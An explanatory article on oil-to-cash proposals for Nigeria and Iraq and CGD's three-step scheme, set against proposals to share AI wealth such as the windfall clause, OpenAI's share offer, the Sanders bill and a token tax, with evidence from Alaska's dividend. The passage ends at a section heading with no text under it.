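# Oil-to-cash: paying resource revenues directly to citizens, as a model for sharing AI wealth

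## The original proposals for Nigeria, Iraq and other oil states

Oil-to-cash is a proposal for governments that earn large sums from oil, gas or minerals. The government pays some or all of that revenue to its citizens in equal shares, under a published rule, and then taxes part of it back to pay for public services. The name comes from the Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington research organization that promoted the scheme between 2010 and 2015, but the idea is older. The economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian worked out a version for Nigeria in 2003, and a year later Subramanian and CGD's president, Nancy Birdsall, adapted it to Iraq. Their aim was political as much as charitable. They reasoned that a government that has to ask its citizens for money will treat them better than one that relies on oil revenue. Some proposals to share the wealth from artificial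 intelligence are now similar in outline, though most cite Alaska's oil dividend as their precedent, not CGD.

### Rent and the resource curse

The money at issue is economic rent, meaning income from an asset beyond what it takes to bring the asset into use. If a barrel of oil sells for $70 and costs $20 to find, pump and ship, including a normal profit for the company, the other $50 is rent. The World Bank estimates rent similarly, according to Our World in Data. It subtracts the average cost of producing a commodity from its price and multiplies the result by the quantity extracted.

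A rentier state lives mainly on rents and so has little need to tax its citizens. The economist Hazem Beblawi, later prime minister of Egypt, wrote the classic account of such states in the Arab world. In the Belfer Center's summary, these rents come from abroad, take little work to generate and go mainly to the government. *Oil to Cash* (Moss 2011) explains the political worry through the history of England and France. Rulers there who needed money for wars had to bargain with taxpayers, who wanted services, rights and a say in return, whereas a ruler with oil can avoid that bargain.

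The resource curse is the claim that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly, or suffer worse government, because of that wealth. Economists have offered several mechanisms. One is that volatile commodity prices make government budgets unstable. Another is Dutch disease, named after the Netherlands' experience with natural gas. A resource boom pushes up the currency, which makes the country's other exports more expensive abroad, and its factories and farms shrink. A third is that people compete to capture the resource revenue, and this corrupts courts, ministries and elections.

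Nigeria seemed to suffer from all three. In *Addressing the Natural Resource Curse*, Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian (2003) estimated that the country had earned about $350 billion from oil over 35 years, in 1995 prices and after payments to the foreign oil companies. Yet income per head was no higher in 2000 than in 1965. The share of Nigerians living on less than a dollar a day rose from about 36 percent in 1970 to just under 70 percent in 2000. Over the same period, the richest 2 percent of the population went from earning as much as the poorest 17 percent to earning as much as the poorest 55 percent.

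### How the authors measured the damage

To find out which mechanism mattered, Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian compared 71 countries using two linked equations. Without their control variables, the equations are:

growth = a + γ × institutions + λ × resources + error

institutions = b + τ × resources + error

Growth here is the average annual growth of income per head from 1970 to 1998, institutions is an index of the rule of law, and resources is the share of natural resources in a country's exports or in its GDP. The controls include income in 1970, primary schooling, malaria and the volatility of export prices. Substituting the institutions equation into the growth equation gives the total effect of resources on growth as λ + γτ, where λ is the direct effect and γτ is the effect through institutions.

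Estimating γ is hard because growth also improves institutions (a richer country can pay its judges, for example). The paper therefore relies on differences in institutional quality that can be predicted from the share of people who speak English or another major Western European language. This assumes that language affects growth only through institutions, which is open to doubt because a shared language also helps trade. But the method was standard at the time, and the damage to institutions also appeared when the paper used the death rates of colonial settlers instead.

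Their estimates of λ were statistically insignificant and changed sign from one version to another, while their estimates of τ were always negative. In their worked example, the resource share of exports has a standard deviation (roughly a country's typical distance from the average) of 28.8 percentage points. Each point goes with a drop of 0.009 in the rule-of-law index, so a rise of one standard deviation lowers the index by 28.8 × 0.009 = 0.259, about a quarter of the index's standard deviation. Each unit of the index adds 1.43 percentage points to annual growth, so growth falls by 0.259 × 1.43 = 0.37 points a year (printed as 0.36 in the paper). Over the 28 years of the study, that loss leaves income per head about a tenth lower than it would have been.

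The 1.43 estimate is imprecise. Its standard error is 0.789, so the usual 95 percent interval runs from slightly below zero to almost 3. Measuring resources against GDP instead of exports gives 1.16 with a standard error of 0.51, and that interval stays above zero. The paper's evidence that resources harm institutions is much stronger than its evidence on how much that harm slows growth.

The harm came from fuel and minerals. Food and agricultural raw materials had no consistent effect on institutions, which makes sense if the problem is capture: an oil field yields a huge rent in one place, while the income from cocoa is scattered over many farms. The damage also grew with the share. Countries where fuel and minerals made up more than 20 percent of exports scored 0.39 lower on the index than the rest, other things equal, and those above 80 percent scored 0.97 lower. (Some of that increase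 would probably appear even if each extra point did the same harm, because the countries above 80 percent lie so much further from the others.)

Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian accepted that resources might still be a blessing on balance. In the version of the equations that simply marks the major oil exporters, oil reduces annual growth by about 1.2 percentage points by lowering the rule-of-law index, but directly adds about 1.6 points. They wanted to remove the institutional damage.

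Economists still dispute the resource curse. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov) reviewed 402 estimates from 33 studies and found that about 40 percent of papers report a negative effect on growth, 40 percent no effect and 20 percent a positive one. Overall support for the curse was weak after allowing for journals' preference for striking results. *The Paradox of Plenty*, a larger review of 69 studies, found a mild curse, and only in developing countries. *Natural resources and development* (Daw, 2025) found that resource rents raised income per head across 130 countries, mainly because of their effect in very rich countries.

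The distinction between a direct gain from resources and a loss through weaker institutions has held up better. The Brookings commentary *Are natural resources a curse, a blessing, or a double-edged sword?* describes a study of more than 100 countries in which the two roughly cancel. In that study, the institutional loss is linked to how much a country depends on resources, not how much it has. Canada and the Republic of Congo each had resource rents of around $1,200 per head in 2013, but these were 2.3 percent of GDP in Canada and 42.3 percent in Congo. *The Natural Resources Curse and Critical Raw Materials* (Viguié, 2026) criticises the whole literature on the grounds that dependence is partly a result of how the rest of the economy is doing. A country whose other industries have failed will look dependent on oil even if oil did not cause the failure.

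### Why they blamed waste

Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian had linked the resource curse in general to institutions, but they still had to show that this explained Nigeria's decline. They thought the facts pointed to waste rather than Dutch disease, which most accounts treated as a central cause.

Nigeria invested its oil money, and its stock of buildings and machines grew by 14 percent a year during the oil booms from 1973 to 1980, roughly tripling. The state did much of the spending. But productivity fell by an average of 1.2 percent a year from 1965 to 2000. Factories ran at 77 percent of capacity in 1975 and at about 35 percent in later years. The government spent heavily on a giant steel complex at Ajaokuta, which decades later had yet to produce a commercial ton of steel.

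Dutch disease does not explain this record well. The theory predicts that the real exchange rate rises with the oil price, but in Nigeria the two were almost unrelated. Manufacturing should also have shrunk, but its share of the economy grew during the booms because the government had decided to build factories, while farming's share fell from 68 to 35 percent. When the currency then lost value for nearly 15 years, both sectors should have recovered, but neither did for long.

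The case is good but not conclusive. When Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian added a separate term for Nigeria to their equations, they found that the country had grown faster than its characteristics predicted, which is odd given how badly its development had failed. They attributed half a percentage point of lost growth a year to poor institutions, which accounts for only a small part of the poverty they describe. In the journal version (2013), they kept the proposal but softened the abstract, writing that waste and poor institutions "appear to have been responsible" and removing the phrase that dismissed Dutch disease.

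### The Nigerian design

To keep easy money from corrupting the state, Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian proposed making Nigeria's public finances resemble those of a country without oil. They wanted the constitution to give every Nigerian an equal share of the oil proceeds, but then limited this to adults because a payment for each child would reward larger families. They also considered paying only women, citing research that links women's standing in the household to development, but doubted that Nigerians would accept it.

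Payments would go out once or twice a year to people on the new voter register, ideally into bank accounts. Oil companies would separately report what they had paid the government, so that auditors could catch officials who understated the total. The oil-producing regions would not get a larger share; the government would instead deal with pollution there through ordinary taxes and spending.

Eventually all the money would go to the public. The government would keep a shrinking share during a transition, and after that it would have to tax people and companies, as other governments do, to pay for schools, roads and police. The paper conceded that handing out money and then taxing some of it back wastes administrative effort, but argued that the change in officials' incentives was worth it.

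They also expected theft, but argued that a constitutional right to the payment would let a Nigerian who never received it go to court, whereas one whose clinic never opens has nobody obvious to sue. They rated the courts among the few Nigerian institutions that worked. They hoped, without arguing the point in much depth, that a radical promise would rally the public against the politicians and officers who lived off the oil in a way that a modest reform would not.

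The paper puts the payment at about $140 for each "household", then converts this to $425 "per capita" at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for Nigeria's lower prices, or roughly $760 per adult. Although the wording mixes households and individuals, the $140 is probably an amount per person, because the price adjustment alone could plausibly raise it to $425. The paper estimates that the payment would equal about 43 percent of income per head and would grow once Nigeria exploited its natural gas.

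The regressions do not test this remedy. They compare countries with more and less oil, and no country in the sample had given its oil money to the public and funded its government through taxes instead. The paper describes the claim that officials would find tax money harder to misuse than oil money as "our reading of the evidence". Later work on taxation and accountability bears on whether that reading is correct.

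The paper also rejects the alternative of a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into such a fund and pays residents a dividend from the earnings. The paper argues that oil had already ruined the Nigerian institutions that would have to guard the fund, and that the temptation to raid it would grow with the balance. It considers Norway a poor model for Nigeria because Norway had sound institutions before it found oil. It adds that a country that wanted to save for later could leave the oil in the ground.

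### What changed for Iraq

In *Saving Iraq From Its Oil*, Birdsall and Subramanian (2004) proposed the idea for Iraq, where they saw an opening because the country was about to write a new constitution under foreign occupation. Iraq was richer than Nigeria, and with the old regime gone, there were fewer vested interests to resist.

The Iraq proposal kept the constitutional right but gave it to households instead of adults, and fixed it for a minimum of, say, ten years, during which no Iraqi government, even an elected one, could change the arrangement. The international community would supervise, ideally through the United Nations. The proposal acknowledged that this meant giving up some sovereignty, but argued that it would protect the sovereignty of the Iraqi people. The restriction still fits awkwardly with the scheme's aim of making the government answer to voters, because neither could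 have decided the country's largest fiscal question during that period.

Birdsall and Subramanian also changed the share, proposing that Iraq distribute at least 50 percent of its oil revenue to citizens. They thought 100 percent was probably infeasible because Iraq had to rebuild after the war and service its debts, and could not yet raise the money through taxes.

Much of the article argues against the two main alternatives, privatization and oil funds. Privatization, they wrote, tends to hand immensely valuable assets to a few well-connected people, as it had in Russia, and the new owners then have the money to buy political influence. Oil funds had done well in Norway but poorly in most other places, because legal limits on spending depend on the press, courts and voters to enforce them. Venezuela had changed its fund's spending rules six times in a few years and nearly emptied it. Chad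 had set up a fund as a condition of a World Bank loan, but its president still spent the first oil money on an airplane.

Birdsall and Subramanian then addressed two standard objections to paying citizens directly. One was that the state would lose the revenue it needs to steady the economy when oil prices move. They replied that distribution passes the swings on to households, which handle them better than governments do in countries with weak institutions. But the research that Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian had cited found that private recipients saved about as much of a windfall as governments did, so households' advantage lies in how well they invest it. The treasury also remains exposed to oil prices. If it keeps half the revenue and taxes the dividend, a fall in the oil price reduces both sources of income.

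The other objection was that paying money out and taxing it back is wasteful. Birdsall and Subramanian granted that this "has some logic" but said the gain from public scrutiny outweighs the cost. A government that can raise another dollar at no cost has little reason to spend it well. In their view, good government requires that raising money be costly, so this inefficiency was a large part of the proposal's purpose.

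### CGD's three steps

Iraq never adopted the plan, but it interested Todd Moss, a colleague of Birdsall's at CGD. Ghana found oil in 2007, and in 2009 Moss and Lauren Young proposed a similar distribution there. In 2025, Moss recalled his frustration that people usually advised new oil states to "be like Norway" without saying how.

By November 2010 CGD had an "Oil to Cash initiative". It commissioned *Giving Money Away?* (Gillies 2010), a study of the politics. Moss's foreword to the study already contains the core of the scheme: universal, transparent and regular payments, which the state then taxes as normal income. Gillies cautioned that leaders use oil money to stay in power, so they will pay the public only where the public's support is worth more to them than that of the insiders who would otherwise get the money. She also warned that payments might become another form of patronage.

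Moss added a second argument in his 2011 paper. Mexico, Brazil, South Africa and many other countries were already giving cash to poor families, with good measured results, and mobile phones and fingerprint identification had made payments cheaper. He contrasted this with spending through ministries. In Uganda, a survey in the 1990s found that 87 percent of non-wage education spending disappeared before it reached the schools. Unlike the Nigeria paper, his proposal would ideally have included children, and it let governments divide oil revenue between spending, saving and dividends instead of distributing it all. CGD applied the idea to a series of countries, including Uganda in *Oil for Uganda* (2011), and collected the work in a book in 2015.

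*Oil to Cash* (Moss, Lambert and Majerowicz 2015), a brief that summarizes the book, reduces the scheme to three steps. First, the government puts all its resource income, including royalties, taxes and the signing bonuses companies pay for contracts, into a separate and transparent fund. Second, it pays every citizen an equal dividend from the fund, on a fixed schedule and by a formula simple enough for people to check. Third, it taxes part of the dividend back, perhaps by withholding at first, and uses the same identity records and bank accounts to build a general tax system.

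The brief includes a sample card that a government might hand out to explain the calculation. A country of 10 million people earns $1 billion from its resources. Half goes to the public budget and half to citizens, who each get $50 and pay a 20 percent tax on it, leaving them $40. The state ends up with $600 million, of which only $100 million has passed through citizens' hands. Under the Nigerian proposal, all of the government's oil money would eventually have done so. If people watch their government because it taxes them, CGD's example gives them much less reason to, at least until the wider tax system exists.

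CGD also brought back the fund that the Nigeria paper had rejected. Moss, like Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian, distrusted savings funds. He pointed out that once Chad had its pipeline, it repaid the World Bank and repealed the law reserving most of the oil money for development, and that no group of Chadians had enough at stake to stop it. In his plan, revenue would mainly pass through the fund, in public view, on its way to the budget and the dividend. The dividend would give millions of people a reason to guard the fund. In the 2015 brief, however, the fund is also meant to smooth volatile revenue. It can do that only by saving money in good years, and Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian had warned against letting a balance grow under weak institutions.

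## Collecting the money: oil royalties compared with AI taxes, shares and pledges

CGD's first step, putting all resource income into one transparent fund, depends on the government receiving that income. Governments generally receive oil income but mostly do not yet receive AI income, and proposals to share AI wealth differ widely in how they would collect it.

### Why oil rent is easy to collect

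An oil company that dislikes a government's terms can take its rigs and engineers elsewhere, but it has to leave the oil field behind, and another company will usually bid for it. In most countries the state also owns the oil underground, so it deals with oil companies as a landlord. The main exception is the United States, where private landowners own much of the oil. Governments can also check what companies owe, because meters count the barrels and crude oil has a world price.

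A contract clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Windfall Profits Clause in Contracts* shows how little information a government needs. It concerns oil valued at the Kenyan port of Mombasa, and gives the state an extra payment for any quarter in which the price exceeds $50 a barrel, adjusted for inflation:

payment = company's share of the profit oil × 26% × (price − $50)

Profit oil is what remains after the company has recovered its costs. If the company's share is a million barrels and the price is $70, it pays 1,000,000 × 0.26 × $20 = $5.2 million.

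Taxing rent also does little harm to production. A government could take $40 of the $50 rent on the $70 barrel described earlier, and the company would still make its normal profit and pump the oil. In practice, governments take too much or too little. A plain royalty takes a percentage of sales, which is easy to check but can make an expensive field not worth developing. A tax on profits avoids that problem but gives the company a reason to exaggerate its costs or to sell oil cheaply to its own affiliates.

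### AI on the same tests

An AI model is a computer file, so its owner can copy it to another country or assign the rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax one, as software and drug companies have long done with their patents. Data centers cannot move once built, and customers rarely move to avoid a tax, so a government can tax data centers and sales to customers more reliably than profits. But companies can still choose where to build their next data center.

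Private companies built and own the leading American AI models, so the government has no lease to auction. To get a share of the money, it has to tax the companies or take their stock, accept it as a gift or buy it. The US government paid $8.9 billion for a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Like any other investor, a government that buys stock at the market price gains only if the stock then does well.

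AI revenue is also harder to measure than oil revenue. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998. If a company adds an AI assistant to its office software and raises the subscription price, nobody can say exactly how much of the revenue comes from AI.

There may also be little rent to collect. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, puts the big American technology companies' spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at about $420 billion. It also cites an investment manager's estimate that the extra spending worldwide from 2026 to 2030 will total about $7.5 trillion. If investors need a 10 percent return on that sum, AI has to earn them $750 billion a year before any of the profit counts as rent, and more to replace the chips as they wear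 out.

Whether profits go beyond that depends on competition. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) suggests that one or a few companies could come to dominate AI, partly because serving one more customer costs so little, but acknowledges that economists were far from agreement. If several companies sell models of similar quality, prices will fall towards cost and users will get most of the benefit. That would be good for the public but leave the treasury little to tax. Oil keeps its rent even under competition because cheap fields are scarce. The price has to cover the cost of producing the most expensive barrel the world needs, and the owner of a cheaper barrel keeps the difference. Advanced chips may be scarce in this way for now, but it is much less clear that models will be.

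### Does the public own part of AI?

Several advocates argue that the public has a moral claim to AI even without legal ownership. The findings of Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, describe AI as "a public resource" that gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, journalism, computer code and conversations. A summary of the bill quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, making a similar point. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents a milder version of the argument, in which sharing profits is partly a way to pay people back for the centuries of work in the training data.

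The comparison with oil is loose. A barrel of oil is gone once it is burned, whereas a novel is still there after a model has been trained on it. Every industry also draws on inherited knowledge, and we do not usually think that a bridge builder owes the public half the company for using calculus. Defenders can answer that AI companies copied the works themselves, on an enormous scale, to make products that compete with the authors. This is a good argument for paying authors and musicians, but a weaker one for paying everybody. A country can claim the oil under its own land, but if the claim to AI wealth belongs to humanity, it is odd that Sanders would pay only people in the United States.

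Jay Chaudhary makes a different case in Capita's *The New Commons* (2025), which mentions public training data only in passing. He argues that the usual defence of large fortunes, as a reward for taking risks and inventing things, fails once AI systems improve themselves and do the inventing. He concludes that wealth from a process nobody fully directs cannot fairly belong to one company, and that the public should share it as residents of Alaska or Alberta share in oil. The argument becomes more relevant as AI does more of its own research, but Chaudhary says little about the owners' claim to the wealth. Whoever paid for a factory normally owns its output, even if the factory runs itself.

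The main objection to treating AI like oil is that a model exists only because somebody paid to build it, whereas oil was there before anyone invested. If governments take too much of the proceeds, investors may build less. The usual reply is that oil needs investment too (companies drill plenty of dry wells), and that rent is by definition what remains after investors have recovered their costs and earned a normal return. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the public has already subsidized AI through basic research, infrastructure and the education of engineers, so it can reasonably ask for something back.

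The reply justifies a tax on rent, but not one that also takes the normal return. Rent and the normal return are hard to tell apart when most ventures fail, because the profits of the few winners have to make up for the losses of the rest. A government that taxes only the winners will mistake some of that compensation for rent.

### The windfall clause

The earliest of the main AI proposals does without government. A company that signs a windfall clause makes a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. O'Keefe and colleagues, who were then at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, measured "large" against world output and offered an illustrative schedule that works like income tax brackets:

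| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of profit within the band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, or slightly under 10 percent of its profit.

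These thresholds are very high. World output was about $110 trillion in 2024, so the 20 percent rate would have started at roughly $1.1 trillion of annual profit. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06 percent of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues placed only one existing company above the first threshold, the oil company Saudi Aramco.

The thresholds are deliberately high so that the promise is cheap to sign. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, supposed that a company had a 1 percent chance of reaching the profits in the example and would then owe the same sum every year forever. They put the expected cost at about $650 million in present value, around 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. The expected cost also matters legally, because directors must act in the company's interest and American courts judge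 a gift by how it looked when the company committed to it.

In return for signing the pledge, the company might get goodwill, easier recruiting and less risk that an angry public later expropriates it. But signing is attractive only while a windfall seems unlikely, because a company that expects one has much more to lose.

A company can avoid the clause by not signing it. A company that has signed might move profits to an affiliate, but the clause could counter this by counting the whole group's profits together. It might also sell its AI business to a company that has not signed, but the sale price would count as profit. O'Keefe and colleagues were more worried that investors would prefer companies that had not signed, and suggested donating shares instead of cash to reduce that disadvantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a mathematical model of a race to build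 powerful AI to show that, when no company is clearly ahead, a suitable clause can make the race fully safe and raise every company's expected payoff. Real companies would still have to agree on a clause before a leader emerged.

O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that taxing the profits might be better overall. But their windfall clause needs the consent of a few companies rather than a political majority, and it can send money across borders, which national taxes seldom do.

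No company is known to have signed the clause, and Strad (2025), on the Effective Altruism Forum, still discussed it as something for future researchers to work out. The nearest precedent was OpenAI's old "capped-profit" structure, which capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment. OpenAI has since restructured and dropped the cap, and its nonprofit foundation holds shares instead. A large block of shares does not by itself produce much money to give away. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation held that amount at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year, less than 0.03 percent of the holdings.

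### OpenAI's offer of shares

In April 2026 OpenAI called for a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in the growth of AI. Later reports suggested that AI companies might donate the shares. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, OpenAI proposed donating 1 to 5 percent of its equity and had discussed the plan with White House officials for more than a year. NBC Palm Springs, citing a July *Financial Times* report, described early talks about OpenAI and the other leading American AI companies each giving 5 percent. OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion. Executives reportedly suggested Alaska's fund as the model.

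This would transfer ownership, so the public would benefit from the companies' growth without waiting for them to report a profit. But the shares would be a gift, so a company could decline to take part or set its own terms. It was unclear in July whether OpenAI's rivals supported the idea. Unless the terms protect the public's stake, it will shrink as the company issues shares to investors and staff. If OpenAI increased its share count by a quarter, a 5 percent stake would become 4 percent. The companies might also expect something in return from a government that both regulates them and owns part of them.

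In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no mechanism existed for such a transfer and that it would probably take an act of Congress. President Trump said that month that he would meet AI companies to discuss public stakes. At the end of August, the Congressional Research Service reported that no details of the White House discussions were public as of July.

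### The Sanders bill

Sanders would make the transfer compulsory and ten times as large. His bill covers corporations and partnerships with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics, or models that took at least 10^25 computing operations to train. Each would issue new shares until the Treasury held half.

To give the Treasury a half stake, a company with 100 shares worth $10 each would have to issue another 100, because 50 would be only a third of the new total. The company would still be worth $1,000, but each of its 200 shares would be worth $5, and an investor who had owned 10 percent would now own 5 percent. The company would pay no cash, and its existing shareholders would bear the whole cost. As Axios pointed out, those shareholders include pension funds and ordinary people's retirement accounts.

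Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but the 50 percent rule applies again whenever the company issues shares, including shares for its employees. Suppose the same company later raises $100 from new investors to build a data center. It must give the Treasury as many new shares as it sells. The company is then worth $1,100, and the Treasury's half has risen from $500 to $550, so half of the new money has in effect gone to the public. This is a heavy charge on the investment that makes AI different from oil, and companies would have good reason to borrow instead.

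The bill has many rules against avoidance. It combines the receipts of companies under common control, raises the Treasury's share to 60 percent for companies that underpay, and requires large buyers of AI products to report their suppliers to the tax authorities. An AI company that reincorporates abroad generally still counts as American if its old owners keep more than half the shares, or if its management and a substantial part of its business stay in the United States. Critics in Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) still expected companies to go offshore. The rules would probably do more to keep existing companies from leaving than to stop founders from starting new ones abroad, where the Treasury would struggle to make them issue shares.

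Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations, so that the Treasury would take half of only those operations. Ninety days looks very short for a company like Microsoft or Amazon, which uses AI in most of what it sells. One advantage of the bill's breadth is that if competition among model developers shifts the rent to chipmakers or data center owners, the public would own half of those businesses too.

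Turning the shares into cash could be difficult. The summary estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could distribute 5 percent a year, or $350 billion. But the distributions must not require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is more than the projected AI investment in the United States for 2026, which the Congressional Research Service puts at roughly $600 billion.

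The summary also says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would still lose value if the companies did, and any payment based on the fund's value would fall too.

The Senate referred the bill to the Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it, and BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, listed no later action and only one sponsor as of mid-August. Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. If it became law, the companies or their shareholders might challenge it in court. The bill calls the transfer an excise tax, presumably in part because the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes but not for taxes it collects.

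### Taxes on value, gains and sales

Altman had proposed something between these two plans in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Each year, large companies would have to pay his American Equity Fund 2.5 percent of their market value in shares, and landowners would have to pay 2.5 percent of the value of their land in cash. If nobody sold the shares, the public would own about 22 percent of each company after ten years (1 − 0.975^10). Companies could try to stay below the size threshold or move abroad, but landowners could do neither, so the land tax is the part of his plan most like a tax on oil.

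Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has suggested several options, including national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a June 2026 essay quoted by Roll Call that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income. Both taxes would be compulsory, but companies can reduce a profit tax by booking profits abroad, and shareholders can put off capital gains tax for decades by not selling.

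In a 2025 interview with Axios, Amodei had earlier suggested a "token tax", under which AI companies might pay about 3 percent of the revenue they earn when people use their models. This is the closest of the AI proposals to an oil royalty. The government would need to know a company's sales but not its costs, though it would have to decide which sales count as AI. If it taxed sales to its own residents, a company would gain nothing by moving its headquarters. Like a royalty, the tax would fall even on companies that were losing money, and companies would probably pass some of it on to their customers.

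## Paying the money out: Alaska, other countries and AI dividends

A government can distribute each year's revenue, or it can invest the revenue and distribute the returns. Suppose a country of 10 million people earns $1 billion a year from oil. If it distributes the revenue, each person gets $100 a year until the oil runs out. If it invests the revenue at 5 percent and distributes only the returns, each person gets $5 after the first year, and the payment takes twenty years to reach $100 but continues after the oil runs out. Alaska invests oil revenue and distributes returns, while the proposal for Nigeria was to distribute the revenue each year, partly because politicians were expected to raid any fund.

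The government also has to decide who qualifies. The Nigerian plan would have paid adults and the Iraqi plan would have paid households, while Alaska pays both adults and children. In *Direct distribution of natural resource revenues as a policy for peacebuilding*, Sandbu (2012) warns that paying some regions more than others would encourage people to move and could revive old conflicts. He also reports that many advocates oppose attaching conditions to the payments, such as school attendance, because a complicated scheme makes theft easier to hide.

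Volatile income is another problem. If a government pays out the average of the last five years' income, one year with no income reduces the payment by about a fifth instead of eliminating it.

### Alaska's fund and dividend

In 1969 a single sale of drilling leases raised $900 million, more than Alaska's annual budget, and the state quickly spent it. Kaznacheev (2026), in *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth*, describes how Governor Jay Hammond then persuaded voters to amend the constitution in 1976 and create the Alaska Permanent Fund. At least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties, lease payments and bonuses go into the fund, and the rest can go straight to the budget. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Alaska distributes part of the earnings on the revenue it saves, and has never distributed the revenue itself as the Nigerian plan intended.

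Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982. Almost anyone who has lived there for a year qualifies, including refugees and permanent residents who are not citizens, but people imprisoned for a felony do not. The state first planned to pay long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck that down. Under the original formula, about half of the fund's average income over five years went to dividends. The fund owns shares, bonds and property around the world, so its earnings now depend much more on financial markets than on Alaskan oil. Oil revenue equalled 12.2 percent of the fund's value in 1982 but only 0.6 percent by 2016.

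Each year since 2018, the state has drawn about 5 percent of the fund's value, averaged over several years, and the legislature has decided how to split the draw between dividends and the government. The averaging keeps the draw steady, but the dividend still depends on each year's budget negotiations. The findings of Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate list payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Kaznacheev calls the 2025 payment the lowest in the program's history after inflation. For 2026 the legislature set a dividend of $1,000, and residents also get $200 for energy costs, according to the governor's office release *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

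Most of the draw now goes to the government. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) reports that the transfer made up about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. Paying $1,200 to 600,000 people costs $720 million, or about 19 percent of a $3.8 billion draw. Paying out the whole draw would give each recipient around $6,300. Legislators have evidently found that they can shrink the dividend as long as they do not abolish it, although Kaznacheev calls it the "third rail" of Alaskan politics.

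### Work and poverty in Alaska

Economists would normally test whether a payment discourages work by comparing people who get it with people who do not. In Alaska nearly everybody gets it. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, therefore built a "synthetic Alaska" out of other states, among them Utah, Wyoming and Washington. They gave each state a weight, with no negative weights and a total of 1, so that the weighted average resembled Alaska from 1977 to 1981 in its employment, ages, schooling and industries. The estimated effect in any later year is then:

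effect = Alaska's employment rate − sum of (each state's weight × its employment rate)

Averaged over 1982 to 2014, the effect on the share of people in work was 0.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −3.0 to +3.3. Jones and Marinescu ran 1,836 placebo comparisons, using other states and other starting years, to see how often a gap that size would arise by chance. About 94 percent produced a larger gap than Alaska's.

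The share of people working part time did rise, by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent, and married women seem to account for much of the increase. Some people probably cut their hours, though others who would not otherwise have worked may have taken part-time jobs.

The employment results show that a collapse in employment is very unlikely, but they do not distinguish a small loss from none. Using a study of lottery winners, Jones and Marinescu calculate that the dividend by itself should lower employment by about 1.7 percentage points. They expect extra local spending to add back about 1.0, for a net loss of 0.7. Both losses lie well inside the interval around their own estimate. They also had only five years of data from before the dividend to match on, and North Slope oil began to flow during those years.

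The evidence on poverty is more straightforward. The University of Alaska Anchorage's *New report from ISER analyzes how PFDs reduce poverty in Alaska* (2017) estimates that dividends have kept the poverty rate 2.5 to 4 percentage points lower each year since 1990. *A rising tide that lifts all boats* (Berman, 2024) estimates that they cut the number of poor Alaskans by 20 to 40 percent. Among rural Indigenous residents, they lowered the poverty rate from 28 percent to less than 22 percent. The benefit has shrunk somewhat since 2000 because the dividend has not kept up with inflation.

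These estimates compare poverty with and without the dividend income. They do not show what would have happened if Alaska had spent the money on something else, such as larger payments to only the poor. Equal payments to everyone also do little to reduce inequality. Berman finds that the dividend lowered the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1, by only 0.02.

### Iran, Mongolia, Bolivia and Suriname

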